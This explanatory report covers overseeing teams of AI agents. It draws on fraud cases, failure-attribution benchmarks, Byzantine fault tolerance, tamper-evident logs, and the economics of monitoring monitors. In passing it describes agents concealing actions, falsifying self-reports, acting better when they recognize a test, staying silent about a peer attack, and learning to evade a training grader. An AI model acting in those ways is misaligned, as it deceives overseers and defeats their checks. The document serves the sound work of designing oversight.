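Leeson could hide the losses because he both traded and ran the back office that settled and recorded the trades. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) points to this lack of separation. It adds that staff reported to more than one manager (a matrix structure), which left it unclear who was overseeing him. The government's statement to Parliament on the official inquiry by the Bank of England's Board of Banking Supervision, printed in Hansard (1995), notes that nobody accepted responsibility for Leeson's activities in 1994. The investigators could not get all the information they wanted, so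 their account has gaps.

Many people read Leeson's figures, including managers in London and the external auditors, but he influenced what they saw. The Independent reports that he gave the auditors falsified information and told staff to shred one copy of the error account's records and give him the other. People who relied on those records had no independent way to check the trades.

The bank came close to fixing the problem. In 1994, its internal auditors recommended that Leeson stop running the back office. On February 6, 1995, an executive worried about mismatched figures went to Singapore. Around the same time, the head of the Singapore office recognized that someone else should take over settlements. The bank failed less than three weeks later.

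Leeson had a modest rank but enough leverage to destroy the bank. The standard protection is separation of duties, in which no one person controls enough steps of a transaction to both misuse it and hide the misuse. For example, one person might authorize a payment, a second make it, a third record it and a fourth compare the record with the bank statement.

In the team that repairs the payment code, the agent that changes the refund code should not also write the test log and release the code to the live shop. A diagram of communication links doesn't show permissions, so an overseer has to list what each agent can change and which records of those changes it can edit.

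Companies can also bring in a second person temporarily, by rotating jobs or requiring employees to take vacations. Among ACFE's cases, organizations with such policies had a median loss of $65,000 and found the fraud after 8 months, compared with $128,000 and 12 months for those without. The policies may not account for the whole difference, because larger organizations adopt them more often and tend to have other controls.

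Separation of duties fails if the people on both sides cooperate. About half of ACFE's cases involved more than one perpetrator, and the median loss rose from $55,000 with one perpetrator to $324,000 with three or more. The median duration was 12 months regardless of the number of perpetrators, so larger groups were not caught sooner, even though any member could have talked.

### What carries over to AI agents

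Greater access should let AI agents do more harm, as it does with people. An agent with permission to issue refunds can do more damage than one that can only read the code, whatever their titles. The durations of human misconduct don't carry over to agents, because an agent can make as many changes in an hour as a person makes in months. For agents, it is better to count the checks that a bad act passes undetected. An executive's fraud that lasts 23 months has probably passed at least one annual audit, and an agent's bad change might pass the same number of reviews in a few minutes.

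Complete logs rule out many of the methods people use to hide fraud. Only 11 percent of ACFE's cases involved no concealment, and the most common method was creating false paper documents. Leeson's control of the back office would have mattered much less if a separate system that he couldn't alter had recorded every trade. However, logs don't remove structural secrecy, and they expose a misleading report only if somebody compares the report with them.

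Unlike a fraud examiner, an overseer of AI agents can start many copies of an agent from the same saved state, put them in a harmless test environment, and vary their permissions to see how often they misbehave. Human records make it hard to separate the effect of being an executive from the effect of being the kind of person who becomes one. With agents, the same model can fill every position, so any consistent difference between positions must come from the positions themselves. The results may still be misleading if the agents recognize the test and behave better than they otherwise would.

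Using copies of the same model also weakens separation of duties, because the copies tend to share the same faults. Barings would have been little safer if a second person with exactly Leeson's inclinations had handled settlements.

Finally, agents have no careers to protect, so the threat of dismissal can't explain their silence, and a share of the recovered money is unlikely to persuade them to speak. They still aren't reliable informants, as the silence about the attack on Hugging Face showed. In the experiment by Ozer and colleagues, whether an agent reported a peer's cheating depended heavily on its model, so an overseer who wants tips from agents should test whether their model reports misconduct.

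## Can the responsible agent be identified after a failure?

When no agent reports a problem, an overseer has to trace the bad result to its cause. Researchers call this failure attribution, which means using the log of a failed run to identify the agent and the step that caused the failure. In tests published through 2026, the best automated tools identified the right agent about 60% of the time, but the right step only 20% to 40% of the time.

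### The decisive error

A failed run usually contains several mistakes, and some of them do no harm. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, therefore look for the decisive error, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have saved the run. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a failed run, replace agent i's action at step t with a correct one, and let the rest of the run follow from the change. The pair (i, t) is decisive if

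Z(original run) = 1 and Z(corrected run) = 0.

If several pairs qualify, the one with the smallest t counts as the cause. Later work, such as *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), mostly keeps this definition.

Suppose the online shop's database stores a $45 payment as 4,500 cents. At step 1, the orchestrator tells a worker that the database stores amounts in dollars. At step 2, the worker writes refund code that treats the amounts as dollars. At step 3, a reviewer approves the code because it matches the assignment, and the shop then refunds $4,500 to a customer who paid $45. The mistake is visible in the worker's code, and either the worker or the reviewer could have prevented the wrong refund by checking the database. But the orchestrator made the decisive error, because its instruction was the earliest step at which a correction would have prevented the wrong refund.

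*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different definition, under which the responsible agent is the one acting at the step where failure becomes inevitable. If a later agent has the job of catching a mistake, the run is still recoverable until that agent misses it. So if the reviewer's job includes checking amounts against the database, the reviewer is responsible instead. An overseer who wants to repair the team needs both answers, because the instruction was wrong and the check didn't work.

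Both definitions apply only to runs that someone knows have failed, so they don't help with undiscovered failures. They also miss an agent that repairs the payment code correctly but copies customers' card numbers to an outside server, unless the overseer counts that as a failure.

### The first benchmark

Zhang, Yin and colleagues collected 184 logs of failed runs in a dataset called Who&When. The agents were trying to answer questions that require web searches, file handling and several steps of reasoning. An algorithm generated a separate team for each of 126 logs, and none of these logs is longer than 10 steps. The other 58 logs came from Magentic-One, a hand-built team with an orchestrator, and are up to 130 steps long.

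Three experts labeled the agent and step responsible for each failure. The labeling took about 84 hours in total, or almost half an hour per log. The experts were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their labels before discussing them. Under their written guideline, if several agents had made mistakes, they were to choose the one whose mistake was most serious. This departs from the formal definition, because that agent need not be the one that erred first.

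GPT-4o then searched the logs for the error in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading one step at a time and stopping at the first error it found, or repeatedly choosing which half of the remaining log contained the error (binary search). The table shows the accuracy of each method, in percent, when GPT-4o was not given the right answer to the original question.

| Method | Generated teams, agent | Generated teams, step | Magentic-One, agent | Magentic-One, step |
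|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| Whole log at once | 51.1 | 13.5 | 53.4 | 3.5 |
| One step at a time | 26.0 | 15.3 | 32.8 | 8.8 |
| Binary search | 30.1 | 16.6 | 36.2 | 6.9 |

On the short logs, every method did worse than random guessing at finding the step. The paper's headline figures, 53.5 percent for agents and 14.2 percent for steps, are averages that include the easier condition, in which the model was given the right answer. The two figures come from different methods.

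Reading the whole log helps a model identify the responsible agent because it can compare all the agents' behavior, but it makes the exact step where the error occurred harder to find. On the longest logs, those of 93 steps or more, all three methods almost never found that step. The approximate location is easier to find. When the model read whole Magentic-One logs, it came within five steps of the error 43 percent of the time, which could still save an overseer a lot of reading.

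The methods were also more useful in aggregate. Across all the Magentic-One logs, each method correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that made decisive errors most often. An overseer might therefore learn which position in a team fails most often, even if the individual verdicts are too unreliable to act on.

### Tools trained to find the cause

Expert labels are expensive, so in *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) labeled the faulty steps by experiment. For each failed run, a model given the right answer proposed a correction to the first step, and the agents continued from there. If the run still failed, the model tried correcting the second step, and so on until a correction led to success. The researchers also corrupted single steps in successful runs, so if a run then failed, they already knew which step was at fault. They trained a small model on more than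 2,000 such examples.

Rerunning a team is a more direct test of cause than reading its log, but agents don't behave identically each time, so a rerun can succeed by luck. As the paper describes the procedure, each step gets one rerun and the search stops at the first success. If an irrelevant correction has a chance r of being followed by success, and k steps come before the true error, the chance of blaming one of them is

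1 − (1 − r)ᵏ.

If r is 10 percent and there are nine earlier steps, the result is 61 percent. An overseer using this method should rerun the corrected and uncorrected versions several times each and compare their success rates.

The trained model nevertheless did well against the experts' labels in Who&When. Without being given the right answer, it correctly named the agent in 64 percent of cases for each kind of team, and the step in 37 percent of the logs from generated teams and 21 percent of those from Magentic-One. Claude Sonnet 4, which had no special training for the task, was less accurate on agents (51 and 50 percent) but about as accurate on steps (39 and 19 percent). Much of the progress on steps may therefore come from better general models, and the models now in use are considerably newer than Claude Sonnet 4.

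Ye, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *A Sober Look at Agentic Misalignment in Automated Workflows*, trained an even smaller model that identified the responsible agent 60.8 percent of the time and the right step 32.7 percent of the time. This isn't clear evidence of further progress, because the training data came partly from Who&When and the test may have been limited to easier cases. Most of the paper's percentages are exact multiples of 1/126, which suggests that the test used only the 126 short logs. The paper also reports that GPT-4o identified the right step 31 percent of the time when it read the whole log, while Zhang, Yin and colleagues found about 13 percent on short logs. Differences in prompts or scoring can evidently change results by as much as the improvements that papers report.

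Chen and colleagues built a benchmark of 220 failed runs, with fuller records than those in Who&When. An agent that could look up any part of the record identified the responsible agent in 59 percent of cases and the responsible step in 26 percent. Letting it rerun the team from a suspected step raised these figures only to 61 and 28 percent. Knowing the right answer to the original task added about six percentage points to each, but an overseer often won't have that answer.

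Recent papers still describe the problem as unsolved. *DCFA* (2026) reports that existing methods often give shallow explanations and perform worse on long logs. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) examines whether models lack the ability to attribute failures or fail to express information they have already encoded. For now, an overseer who replaced whichever agent a tool named would replace the wrong one more than a third of the time, so it is safer to treat the tool's answer as a suggestion of where to look first.

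### Which positions are hardest to trace?

Chen and colleagues report that step accuracy in Magentic-One was 8 percent for the earliest third of decisive errors, 19 percent for the middle third and 52 percent for the latest. They suggest that an early mistake, such as dividing the task badly, may not show until later work fails, whereas a late one tends to leave a visible contradiction nearby. This matters for hierarchies because Magentic-One's failures were concentrated in the early steps, where its orchestrator plans and assigns the work. The other two systems in the benchmark showed no such trend, so the pattern may depend on how a team replans.

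Agents that processed data were easier to identify than those that searched the web (53 against 22 percent in one system), probably because a crashed script leaves a clear trace. The orchestrator in Magentic-One fell in between, at 38 percent. These figures are hard to reconcile with the overall agent accuracy of about 67 percent for both systems, so the ranking is more informative than the exact percentages.

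Researchers disagree about how often orchestrators are at fault. Chen and colleagues attribute 18 to 29 percent of failures to orchestrators and planners, and around half or more to agents that browse the web, edit code or otherwise act on the outside world. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026) finds that the orchestrator caused most failures in each of the four systems it examined, and 79 percent in one.

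The two studies used different systems and different rules for assigning blame. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* attributes planning and routing errors to the orchestrator, and tool-use errors to the agents below it. Chen and colleagues can move the blame to a later agent that should have caught the mistake. An overseer who reads that "most failures come from the orchestrator" should therefore check which rule produced that result.

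None of these studies compares attribution in hierarchical and flat teams. In a hierarchy, an overseer can at least follow the chain of assignments back from a bad result. Peers who all edit the same code may leave no such chain, but they also have no orchestrator whose early mistake affects everyone, so it isn't obvious which kind of team would make failures easier to trace.

### What kinds of failure there are

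Cemri and colleagues (2025) classified what went wrong in failed runs instead of naming who was responsible. They developed their categories from the logs, an approach called grounded theory. They labeled about 200 runs from seven agent systems by hand and built a language-model judge to label more. Their taxonomy, MAST, has 14 types of failure in three groups. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports how failures were distributed across the categories in an early version of the work.

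| Group | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 41.8% | A prompt is ambiguous, or a role is badly defined |
| Coordination between agents | 36.9% | An agent ignores what another agent told it |
| Verification | 21.3% | A check is inadequate |

Many of these failures have no clear single culprit. If a person wrote an ambiguous prompt, an agent that replaces the one that misread it will face the same ambiguity. A coordination failure involves at least two agents, and a verification failure usually means that one agent made a mistake and another let it through. The specification group accounts for 42 percent of the failures, but it includes agents that disobey a clear instruction, so we can't conclude that designers caused them all.

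The taxonomy may also fit some teams poorly. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that Cemri and colleagues derived it from systems whose agents share an orchestrator and a workspace. When each agent keeps its own private context, some of the 14 failure types can't occur, such as the loss of a shared conversation history. Other failures occur that the taxonomy doesn't cover, such as one agent never discovering that another has a capability it needs.

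### When several agents share the cause

Reid and colleagues use the term "diffuse causation" for harm that arises from many individually reasonable actions, with no decisive step. Shen and colleagues found something close to this in a news program that put a sensible-looking ranking formula to the wrong use. In cases of diffuse causation, only the team as a whole can be held responsible.

Existing benchmarks can't test whether a tool recognizes this situation. Under the Who&When guideline, the experts had to choose a single agent even if none had made an obvious mistake, and the models received a similar instruction. A tool trained or scored on these labels learns to name an agent every time.

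The definition also works poorly when two agents make separate mistakes that are each enough to ruin the result. Suppose one worker confuses dollars with cents and another removes the check on refunds. If the overseer corrects only one mistake and reruns the team, the run will still fail because of the other, so neither mistake counts as decisive. Zhang, Yin and colleagues partly avoid this by assuming that the steps after a correction are also corrected. But then an early and fairly minor mistake can count as the cause of a failure that a later agent would have produced anyway.

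The overseer could try correcting two steps at a time, but this can take many more reruns. A run with n steps has n(n − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, so a 30-step run needs up to 435 reruns instead of 30, not counting repeats to rule out luck.

Some newer work doesn't require naming a single responsible agent. *ASCon* (2026) defines the answer as a list of faulty agents, each with its faulty steps and failure types, and *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels for one failure. Such a list would let an overseer record both that the orchestrator gave a wrong instruction and that the reviewer missed it, though it wouldn't show how much each contributed.

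### Incomplete logs

Whether the worker in the refund example looks responsible depends on what the log contains. If the log records only each agent's output for the step, an overseer may see the worker's code but not the full context the worker was given, and so can't tell whether the worker misread the database or followed a bad instruction.

Chen and colleagues measured the effect of such gaps by removing parts of their records. With the full record, the agent that could look things up correctly identified the responsible agent 66 percent of the time and the step 30 percent of the time. Without the inputs that each agent had received, these figures fell to 56 and 19 percent. Also removing the description of the team and its setup lowered them to 54 and 17 percent. Accuracy on the step fell proportionally more because finding the step depends on what an agent knew at a particular moment.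 They also judged that in at least 21 percent of the Who&When cases, a developer could not reliably identify the cause from outputs alone.

Summaries probably make the responsible agent harder to identify than missing inputs do, although these experiments didn't test summaries. A log of outputs still contains each agent's exact words. If a middle manager reports only that "refund amounts now work", the overseer can't see the instruction or the worker's response to it.

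Even a complete log doesn't explain a failure by itself. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that when attribution is weak, a precise record can be paired with the wrong explanation. It recommends blaming the earliest failure that the log gives evidence for. In the refund example, the log supports blaming the orchestrator's instruction only if it also shows how the database stored amounts at the time.

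### When the agent in question keeps the record

An agent's account of its own work is poor evidence of whether it was at fault, even if it doesn't intend to deceive. Ye and colleagues had models review the logs of teams whose agents ran on the same model as the reviewer. The reviewers gave mostly high ratings, even to failed work, and tended to rationalize the decisive errors instead of correcting them. The researchers attribute this to tendencies that copies of a model share.

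They also compared how much different kinds of feedback helped teams running on GPT-4o. Across four benchmarks, feedback from GPT-4o itself raised the success rate by an average of 0.5 percentage points, while a generic message with no information about the run raised it by 1.3 points. Feedback from the separately trained small model raised it by 6 or 7 points (the paper gives two different scores for one benchmark). More than half of that gain came from one set of 30 mathematics problems, so its size is uncertain, but the results give no reason to rely on self-review.

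None of the benchmarks in this section was designed to include an agent that was trying to hide its actions, so accuracy on deliberate misconduct is probably lower than their figures suggest. An orchestrator that deliberately gave the wrong instruction could also write the summary that blames the worker, much as Leeson kept the records of his own trades.

Software can keep the record instead. In the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, a program sat between the agents and their language models and copied every request and response, so no agent wrote or edited its own log. The program recorded tool use only where that information was visible to it. For the payment code, an overseer would therefore also want the payment service's list of refunds, which would show the $4,500 payment regardless of what the agents had written about it.

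## Where should observers be placed, and what does full coverage cost?

Software records are useful only if somebody reads them, and nobody can read everything a busy team produces. Watching takes the least effort at the few positions that every message passes through, which are also where a misbehaving agent can do the most damage. An overseer therefore does best to copy the messages at those positions for an observer outside the team, though even a perfectly placed observer can't confirm a fact that only one agent has witnessed.

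### How many faulty agents can the honest ones outvote?

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) works out how far the members of a network can protect themselves without an outside observer. In its scenario, generals surround a city and communicate by messenger, but some of them are traitors who may do anything. One general sends an order to the rest. All the loyal generals must act on the same order, and if the sender is loyal, it must be the order the sender gave.

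Three members can't achieve this if one of them is faulty. Suppose the orchestrator tells worker A to keep the refund check, and worker B tells A that the orchestrator said to remove it. Either B is lying or the orchestrator gave two different orders, and A can't tell which. Adding a fourth member, worker C, solves the problem. If B is lying, C reports the same order that A received. If the orchestrator gave the three workers different orders, they can exchange what they heard, end up with the same list, and apply a shared rule to make the same choice. In general, tolerating f faulty members takes at least 3f + 1 members. Lamport and colleagues also proved that settling for approximate agreement doesn't lower this number.

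Messages also need enough separate routes. Dolev (1982), in *The Byzantine generals strike again*, proved that agreement is possible if and only if the faulty members make up less than a third of the total and less than half of the network's connectivity. Connectivity is the smallest number of members whose removal would cut some of the others off from each other. So tolerating f faulty members requires at least 2f + 1 routes between any two members, with no go-between on more than one route. With one faulty go-between, three routes still deliver two matching copies of a message, but if there are only two routes, a receiver with two different copies can't tell which is genuine. Dolev's *Unanimity in an Unknown and Unreliable Environment* (1981) shows that the same limits apply when members don't know the network's layout.

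Tolerating one faulty agent therefore requires four agents and three routes between each pair. All three versions of the team that repairs the payment code have enough agents, but both hierarchies have only one route between any two agents. Seven peers have six routes between each pair, one direct and five through another peer, so they can tolerate two faulty agents.

The hierarchies fail only when the faulty agent is the orchestrator or a middle manager. If it is a worker, the other six agents can still agree, because none of their messages pass through it.

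To tolerate one faulty agent, a team needs each agent to have at least three links. Seven agents can have three routes between every pair with 11 well-chosen links instead of all 21, and fifty agents could manage with 75. Reaching agreement takes more messages than a simple announcement, which takes six in a team of seven. With the method that Lamport and colleagues describe, seven fully connected agents need 36 messages to agree on one statement despite one faulty agent, and 156 despite two.

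Extra links won't help if all seven agents run on one model and share a flaw, because all seven may then be faulty at once.

### Signatures and tamper-evident logs

Much of the difficulty arises because a go-between can misquote what it heard. A digital signature prevents this, since only the author can produce it and anyone can check it. If the orchestrator signs its orders, B can't invent one, and two contradictory signed orders prove that the orchestrator is at fault. Lamport and colleagues show that three members are then enough to cope with one faulty member. With signatures, any number of members can be faulty, as long as the honest ones can reach each other through honest go-betweens.

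The table shows how many faulty agents a team of seven can tolerate, wherever they are.

| Arrangement | Links | Routes between the worst-connected pair | Faulty agents tolerated, unsigned | Faulty agents tolerated, signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layered or hub | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Layered, plus two links between branches | 8 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Eleven well-chosen links | 11 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Peers | 21 | 6 | 2 | 5 |

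Signatures alone aren't enough in either hierarchy, because they don't ensure that messages arrive. In the layered team, two extra links are enough if each joins a worker in one branch to a worker in the other. If any one agent is faulty, the other six can then still pass signed messages to each other. The hub team needs five extra links, because its workers are connected only through the orchestrator.

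Signatures can also protect an agent's record of its own actions. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, built a system in which every member of a network keeps a log of the messages it sends and receives. Each entry carries a short code, or hash, calculated from that entry and the code before it:

codeₖ = H(codeₖ₋₁, entryₖ).

The member signs its latest code and attaches it to each message. If the member later changes or deletes an entry, its log no longer matches the codes that others hold. Witnesses also pool the signed codes from a member's contacts and demand a single log that contains all of them, so the member can't show each contact a different history. Such a log would expose a middle manager that gave the orchestrator and a worker contradictory accounts.

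The witnesses in PeerReview detect faults by feeding the logged inputs into a reference copy of the software and comparing the results. This requires software that always gives the same output for the same input. A language-model agent may write something different each time, and no reference copy defines the right answer. The log is still useful because Haeberlen and colleagues designed it to work with other kinds of checkers too, and they give the example of a court inspecting the record of an electronic vote.

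A company that runs all seven agents may not need these methods. Haeberlen and colleagues begin with a simpler design, in which a trusted intermediary carries every message and all members see the same messages in the same order. This is realistic for a company whose own software delivers its agents' messages, though they call it unrealistic for the internet. Tamper-evident logs matter more when the agents belong to different organizations, as when the shop's agent deals with the payment service's agent.

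Neither method helps with a false report from the only witness. Suppose one worker tests a slow confirmation, sees the second refund, and sends everyone the same signed report that nothing went wrong. The other six agents will agree on a falsehood, and the log will preserve it. Haeberlen and colleagues make the same point about a faulty weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale. Other members could detect the error only with a second station or a satellite image. Lamport and colleagues recommend several separate input devices for any important reading, such as more than one radar in a missile defense system.

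Detection may also come too late. PeerReview identifies a fault only after it has affected an honest member, and Haeberlen and colleagues warn that this isn't enough when the harm is irreversible, as when a cash machine pays out money. A wrong refund is much the same, so at least one check on the payment code has to happen before the code can move money, however good the log is.

### Counting what there is to watch

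A hierarchy of n agents in which everyone below the top has one superior has n − 1 channels, while a team of n peers who all talk to each other has n(n − 1) ÷ 2. The table compares teams of seven and fifty. The layered team of fifty has one orchestrator and seven middle managers with six workers each.

| Arrangement | Agents | Channels | Fewest members that together touch every channel |
|---|---|---|---|
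| Layered | 7 | 6 | 2 (the middle managers) |
| Hub | 7 | 6 | 1 (the orchestrator) |
| Peers | 7 | 21 | 6 |
| Layered | 50 | 49 | 7 (the middle managers) |
| Hub | 50 | 49 | 1 (the orchestrator) |
| Peers | 50 | 1,225 | 49 |

Every pair of peers shares a private channel, so covering every channel takes all but one of the seven peers. Three peers would cover 15 of the 21 channels, or 71 percent.

In a hierarchy, one or two members see everything, but they also have the most power to withhold or distort information. The middle managers cover the whole layered team if they are sound, but if one is faulty, the overseer loses sight of half of the workers and may not realize it. The overseer should therefore observe from the middle managers' position without relying on the managers themselves. Software can copy the messages that pass through them directly.

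The number of channels also poorly predicts how much an observer must read. If seven peers post to a shared board, the observer reads one log instead of 21 separate channels, and reads each post once. A worker in a hierarchy has a single channel but may make hundreds of edits that never pass through it.

In the earlier example, the layered team's four workers each made 50 edits and wrote one report. With the middle managers' two reports, the orchestrator's final report and the six assignments, the total is 213 items. The table shows what an outside observer would see, assuming it also has the human's original request.

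| What the observer reads | Channels covered | Items read | Evidence that a manager or the orchestrator dropped the rule against double payment | Evidence that a worker removed the refund check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final report | 0 of 6 | 1 (0.5%) | Only if the report mentions it | Only if the report mentions it |
| All reports | 6 of 6 | 7 (3%) | Only if a report mentions it | Only if a report mentions it |
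| All reports and assignments | 6 of 6 | 13 (6%) | Yes | Only if a report mentions it |
| All reports, assignments and edits | 6 of 6 | 213 (100%) | Yes | Yes |

Every channel can be covered while the observer reads 3 percent of the team's output and has no direct evidence of either problem. The share of items read is a better measure of coverage, but it gives a corrected typo the same weight as a change to the refund code. The six assignments make up less than 3 percent of the items, yet are enough to show whether the rule reached the workers. One observer has to read all six together because, as Anderson warns, watching agents individually can miss harm that is spread across them.

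A "Yes" in the table means only that the observer has the evidence. The observer may still miss the problem, as Cuadron and Gupta's reviewers often missed faults in code they could see.

### Raw messages or summaries

Reports take little effort to read, but an observer who reads only the team's own reports can't independently check the work, even if the observer is outside the team. An observer with the raw messages and edits can compare what an agent reported with what it did.

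Reading the raw material takes a lot of work, though, and in the example edits make up 94 percent of the items. Reid and colleagues list two separate reasons an overseer can fail. Agents may act faster than people can review, and the information needed to reconstruct a decision may be spread across several agents' contexts, so no single record contains all of it. Hiring more reviewers would help with the speed but not with the scattered information.

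Reid and colleagues recommend structured handoffs, in which agents fill in fixed fields instead of writing free text. A program can then check every handoff for missing entries with very little computation. If each assignment had a field for the human's constraints, software could compare it with the original request and stop any assignment that left out the rule against double payment. They also suggest logging both each message and what the receiving agent inferred from it, which would help show where a misunderstanding began. Because the agent records its own inference, the record is better evidence of honest errors than of deliberate misconduct.

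An outside agent could instead read everything and summarize it for the human. The human then no longer depends on the team's own reports, but that agent has the same power as an orchestrator over what the human believes. The human can limit that power by reading a random sample of the raw items behind each summary.

An observer that reads raw messages sees the same arguments that influenced the agents, a disadvantage that summaries partly avoid. In the attack on Hugging Face, some agents reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing so. Anderson considers it an open question whether such influence can spread to monitors.

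### Who monitors the monitor?

Every observer raises the question of who checks the observer, which the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz asked about firms in 1972. They answered that the monitor should own the firm, keeping whatever remains after paying everyone else and so losing money by checking carelessly. In a team of agents, the nearest equivalent is the human who bears the losses, but that human has the least time to read the agents' work.

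Rahman (2010), in *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?*, argues that the monitor doesn't have to be the owner. Suppose Ann owns a restaurant and pays Bob to compare the cash in the till with the night's bills. If she pays the same whatever Bob reports, he has no reason to count. If she pays a bonus for finding a mismatch, he can report one without counting. So Ann sometimes secretly takes money from the till. She pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch on those nights and no mismatch on other nights, so he can be sure of his wage only by counting.

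Rahman's scheme pays a monitor more for correctly reporting the rarer outcome. Suppose 90 percent of cases are sound and 10 percent contain a planted fault. A correct report of "sound" earns 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.11, and a correct report of "faulty" earns 1 ÷ 0.1, or 10. A monitor that always gives the same answer without looking earns 1 on average, while a perfect one earns 2. If all correct answers counted equally, a monitor that approved everything would score 90 percent.

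An overseer can use the same scoring to choose between AI reviewers, even though they aren't paid. A reviewer's average score is the share of sound work it approves plus the share of faulty work it rejects. Claude Opus 5.5 would score 1.15 on Cuadron and Gupta's programs, and the other three reviewers in the earlier table would score between 1.02 and 1.04. These programs were hard cases, and all four reviewers did only slightly better than the average of 1 that a reviewer would get without looking at the work.

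Organizations already use planted tests. Rahman's examples include US airport security, which superimposes images of bombs on inspectors' screens, and police departments that leave wallets of marked money near officers to see whether the officers turn them in. These cases show the method is practical, but Rahman doesn't measure how much it improves monitoring. Planted tests fail if the monitor learns which cases are tests, for example from the worker who planted the fault. For the payment code, the overseer should plant faults in a copy that can't reach the live shop, and no agent in the team should know which copy has the planted faults.

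Another answer is to add a monitor for the monitor, then another for that one. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, shows why this can fail when neighbors in the chain can make deals. A monitor who discovers wrongdoing can accept payment to hide it, so the reward for reporting must be at least as large as the punishment the wrongdoer wants to avoid. The monitor must also face a punishment large enough to discourage false accusations, which means that the next monitor needs a still larger reward. If an investigation costs c, uncovers real wrongdoing with probability λ, and can earn at most R, each reward must be larger than the last by a factor of at least

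1 ÷ (1 − (1 − λ) × c/R).

When λ is 1/2 and c is R/10, the factor is about 1.05, and the required reward exceeds R within 45 more monitors. Each monitor investigates honestly only if the next one does, so honest investigation then fails at the end of the chain and, in turn, at every earlier monitor.

Strulovici also discusses a proposal by the economist Leonid Hurwicz to close the chain into a circle, so that A, B and C monitor one another. The objection is that each monitor can then indirectly influence its own monitor. A flat team whose members review each other's work has this structure.

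The proof assumes monitors with no ethical motives, and Strulovici concludes that institutions depend on some people behaving ethically. Unlike these monitors, AI agents behave as they do mainly because of training, not payment. A chain of AI reviewers could therefore work if at least one is reliably honest and able to alert the human, but adding reviewers doesn't ensure that the chain includes such a reviewer.

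*Monitoring Teams of AI Agents* (Ray, 2025) applies the economic approach to AI. In its model, a supervisory agent spends resources to measure its workers' performance more accurately, and it needs incentives of its own. The model implies that the best supervisors should oversee the best workers, which is a reason not to save money by having a weak agent review a strong worker's output. But the model assumes that agents respond to rewards and penalties, and Ray did not test it on real agents.

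Evidence that anyone can check is a more reliable way to end the regress. In PeerReview, a witness that accuses a member has to supply the signed log entries, which any other member can verify. Nobody has to trust the witness, and an honest member can always defend itself. Similarly, a reviewer of the payment code could supply a test that triggers the second refund, and the human could run it without trusting the reviewer. This works for accusations but less well for approvals, because no single test proves that code has no faults.

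### Four ways to add a check

An overseer who can't read everything can still add checks that bring particular positions into view.

| Check | What it brings into view | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Skip-level check | A middle manager that filters its workers' reports | The orchestrator's own conduct, and anything the workers leave out |
| Second evidence path | Any agent that misreports the fact in question | Facts that nobody thought to test |
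| Random audit | Every position from which the auditor draws items | A single bad act |
| Observer on a different model | Faults that copies of one model share | Faults common to both models |

In a skip-level check, a superior reads reports from two levels down. If all four workers in the layered team also report directly to the orchestrator, neither middle manager can hide a warning about refunds. This adds four reports, but the orchestrator remains a cut point between the two branches and the human. To check the orchestrator, the human has to read what the middle managers or workers wrote. No experiment described so far tests skip-level checks on agents directly. In the closest evidence, from Zhou and colleagues, a second route helped greatly when evidence went missing but hardly reduced silent failures.

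Adding a second, independent source of evidence has the strongest experimental support. In *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*, this cut joint approval of unsafe proposals by more than half. It can also help at the top of a hierarchy. If a separate test server sends its results straight to the human, the orchestrator can't misreport them unnoticed. One test of a slow confirmation takes far less work than reading 200 edits, although it checks only one thing.

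Random audits can cover every position, but they are better at catching habits than single acts. An auditor who opens a random 5 percent of items has a 5 percent chance of opening any particular bad edit. If an agent makes 20 bad edits, the chance of opening at least one is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64 percent.

The auditor also has to recognize a bad edit when it opens one. In Cuadron and Gupta's test, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 23 percent of faulty work. With a reviewer that performs at that rate, the chance of catching at least one bad edit falls to about 1 percent when there is one and 21 percent when there are 20, if the reviewer's mistakes are independent. Removing the refund check takes only one edit, so the overseer should check every change to the refund code and audit the rest at random.

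PeerReview shows that an overseer who accepts a small chance of failure needs far fewer witnesses. In a network of 1,000 members, of which up to 100 may be faulty, each member needs 100 witnesses to guarantee that it or one of its witnesses is honest. If the overseer accepts a 1 percent chance that some member has only faulty witnesses, the formula that Haeberlen and colleagues give requires five per member. The formula assumes that faults are spread at random, which is doubtful for witnesses that run on the same model.

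Even a few witnesses add a lot of network traffic and computation when they check everything. In an email system, assigning five witnesses to each member raised traffic per member from 18.0 to 80.5 kilobits per second. File servers with two witnesses each handled about a third of their normal load, because each server also had to repeat the work of two others. Postponing the checks to quiet periods restored almost full speed during short bursts. But agents that can make thousands of changes in a few minutes could build a lot of work on a fault before a postponed check finds it.

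Random audits may also protect agents that report problems. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, study a principal who depends on one informed monitor to learn about an agent's misconduct. If the principal steps in only after a complaint, the agent can work out who complained and retaliate. Auditing at times without a complaint makes this harder. Among AI agents, a middle manager could retaliate by withholding work from a worker that reported it, much as the agents in Shen and colleagues' consultancy left objectors out of later messages.

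Anderson argues for running an observer on a different model from the agents it monitors, because when one copy of a model becomes misaligned in a particular situation, other copies in that situation are likely to become misaligned too, and a monitor on the same model might as well. Changing the model doesn't give the observer a new position to watch from, but in the commit-gate experiment it also helped much less than adding an independent source of data.

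Anderson also warns against relying on an extra language-model grader during training. If bad behavior still earns a high reward, training may teach agents to behave badly in ways the grader doesn't detect. An overseer who uses an observer's verdicts to train a team should therefore keep a second observer whose verdicts are never used in training, and compare the two observers' verdicts.
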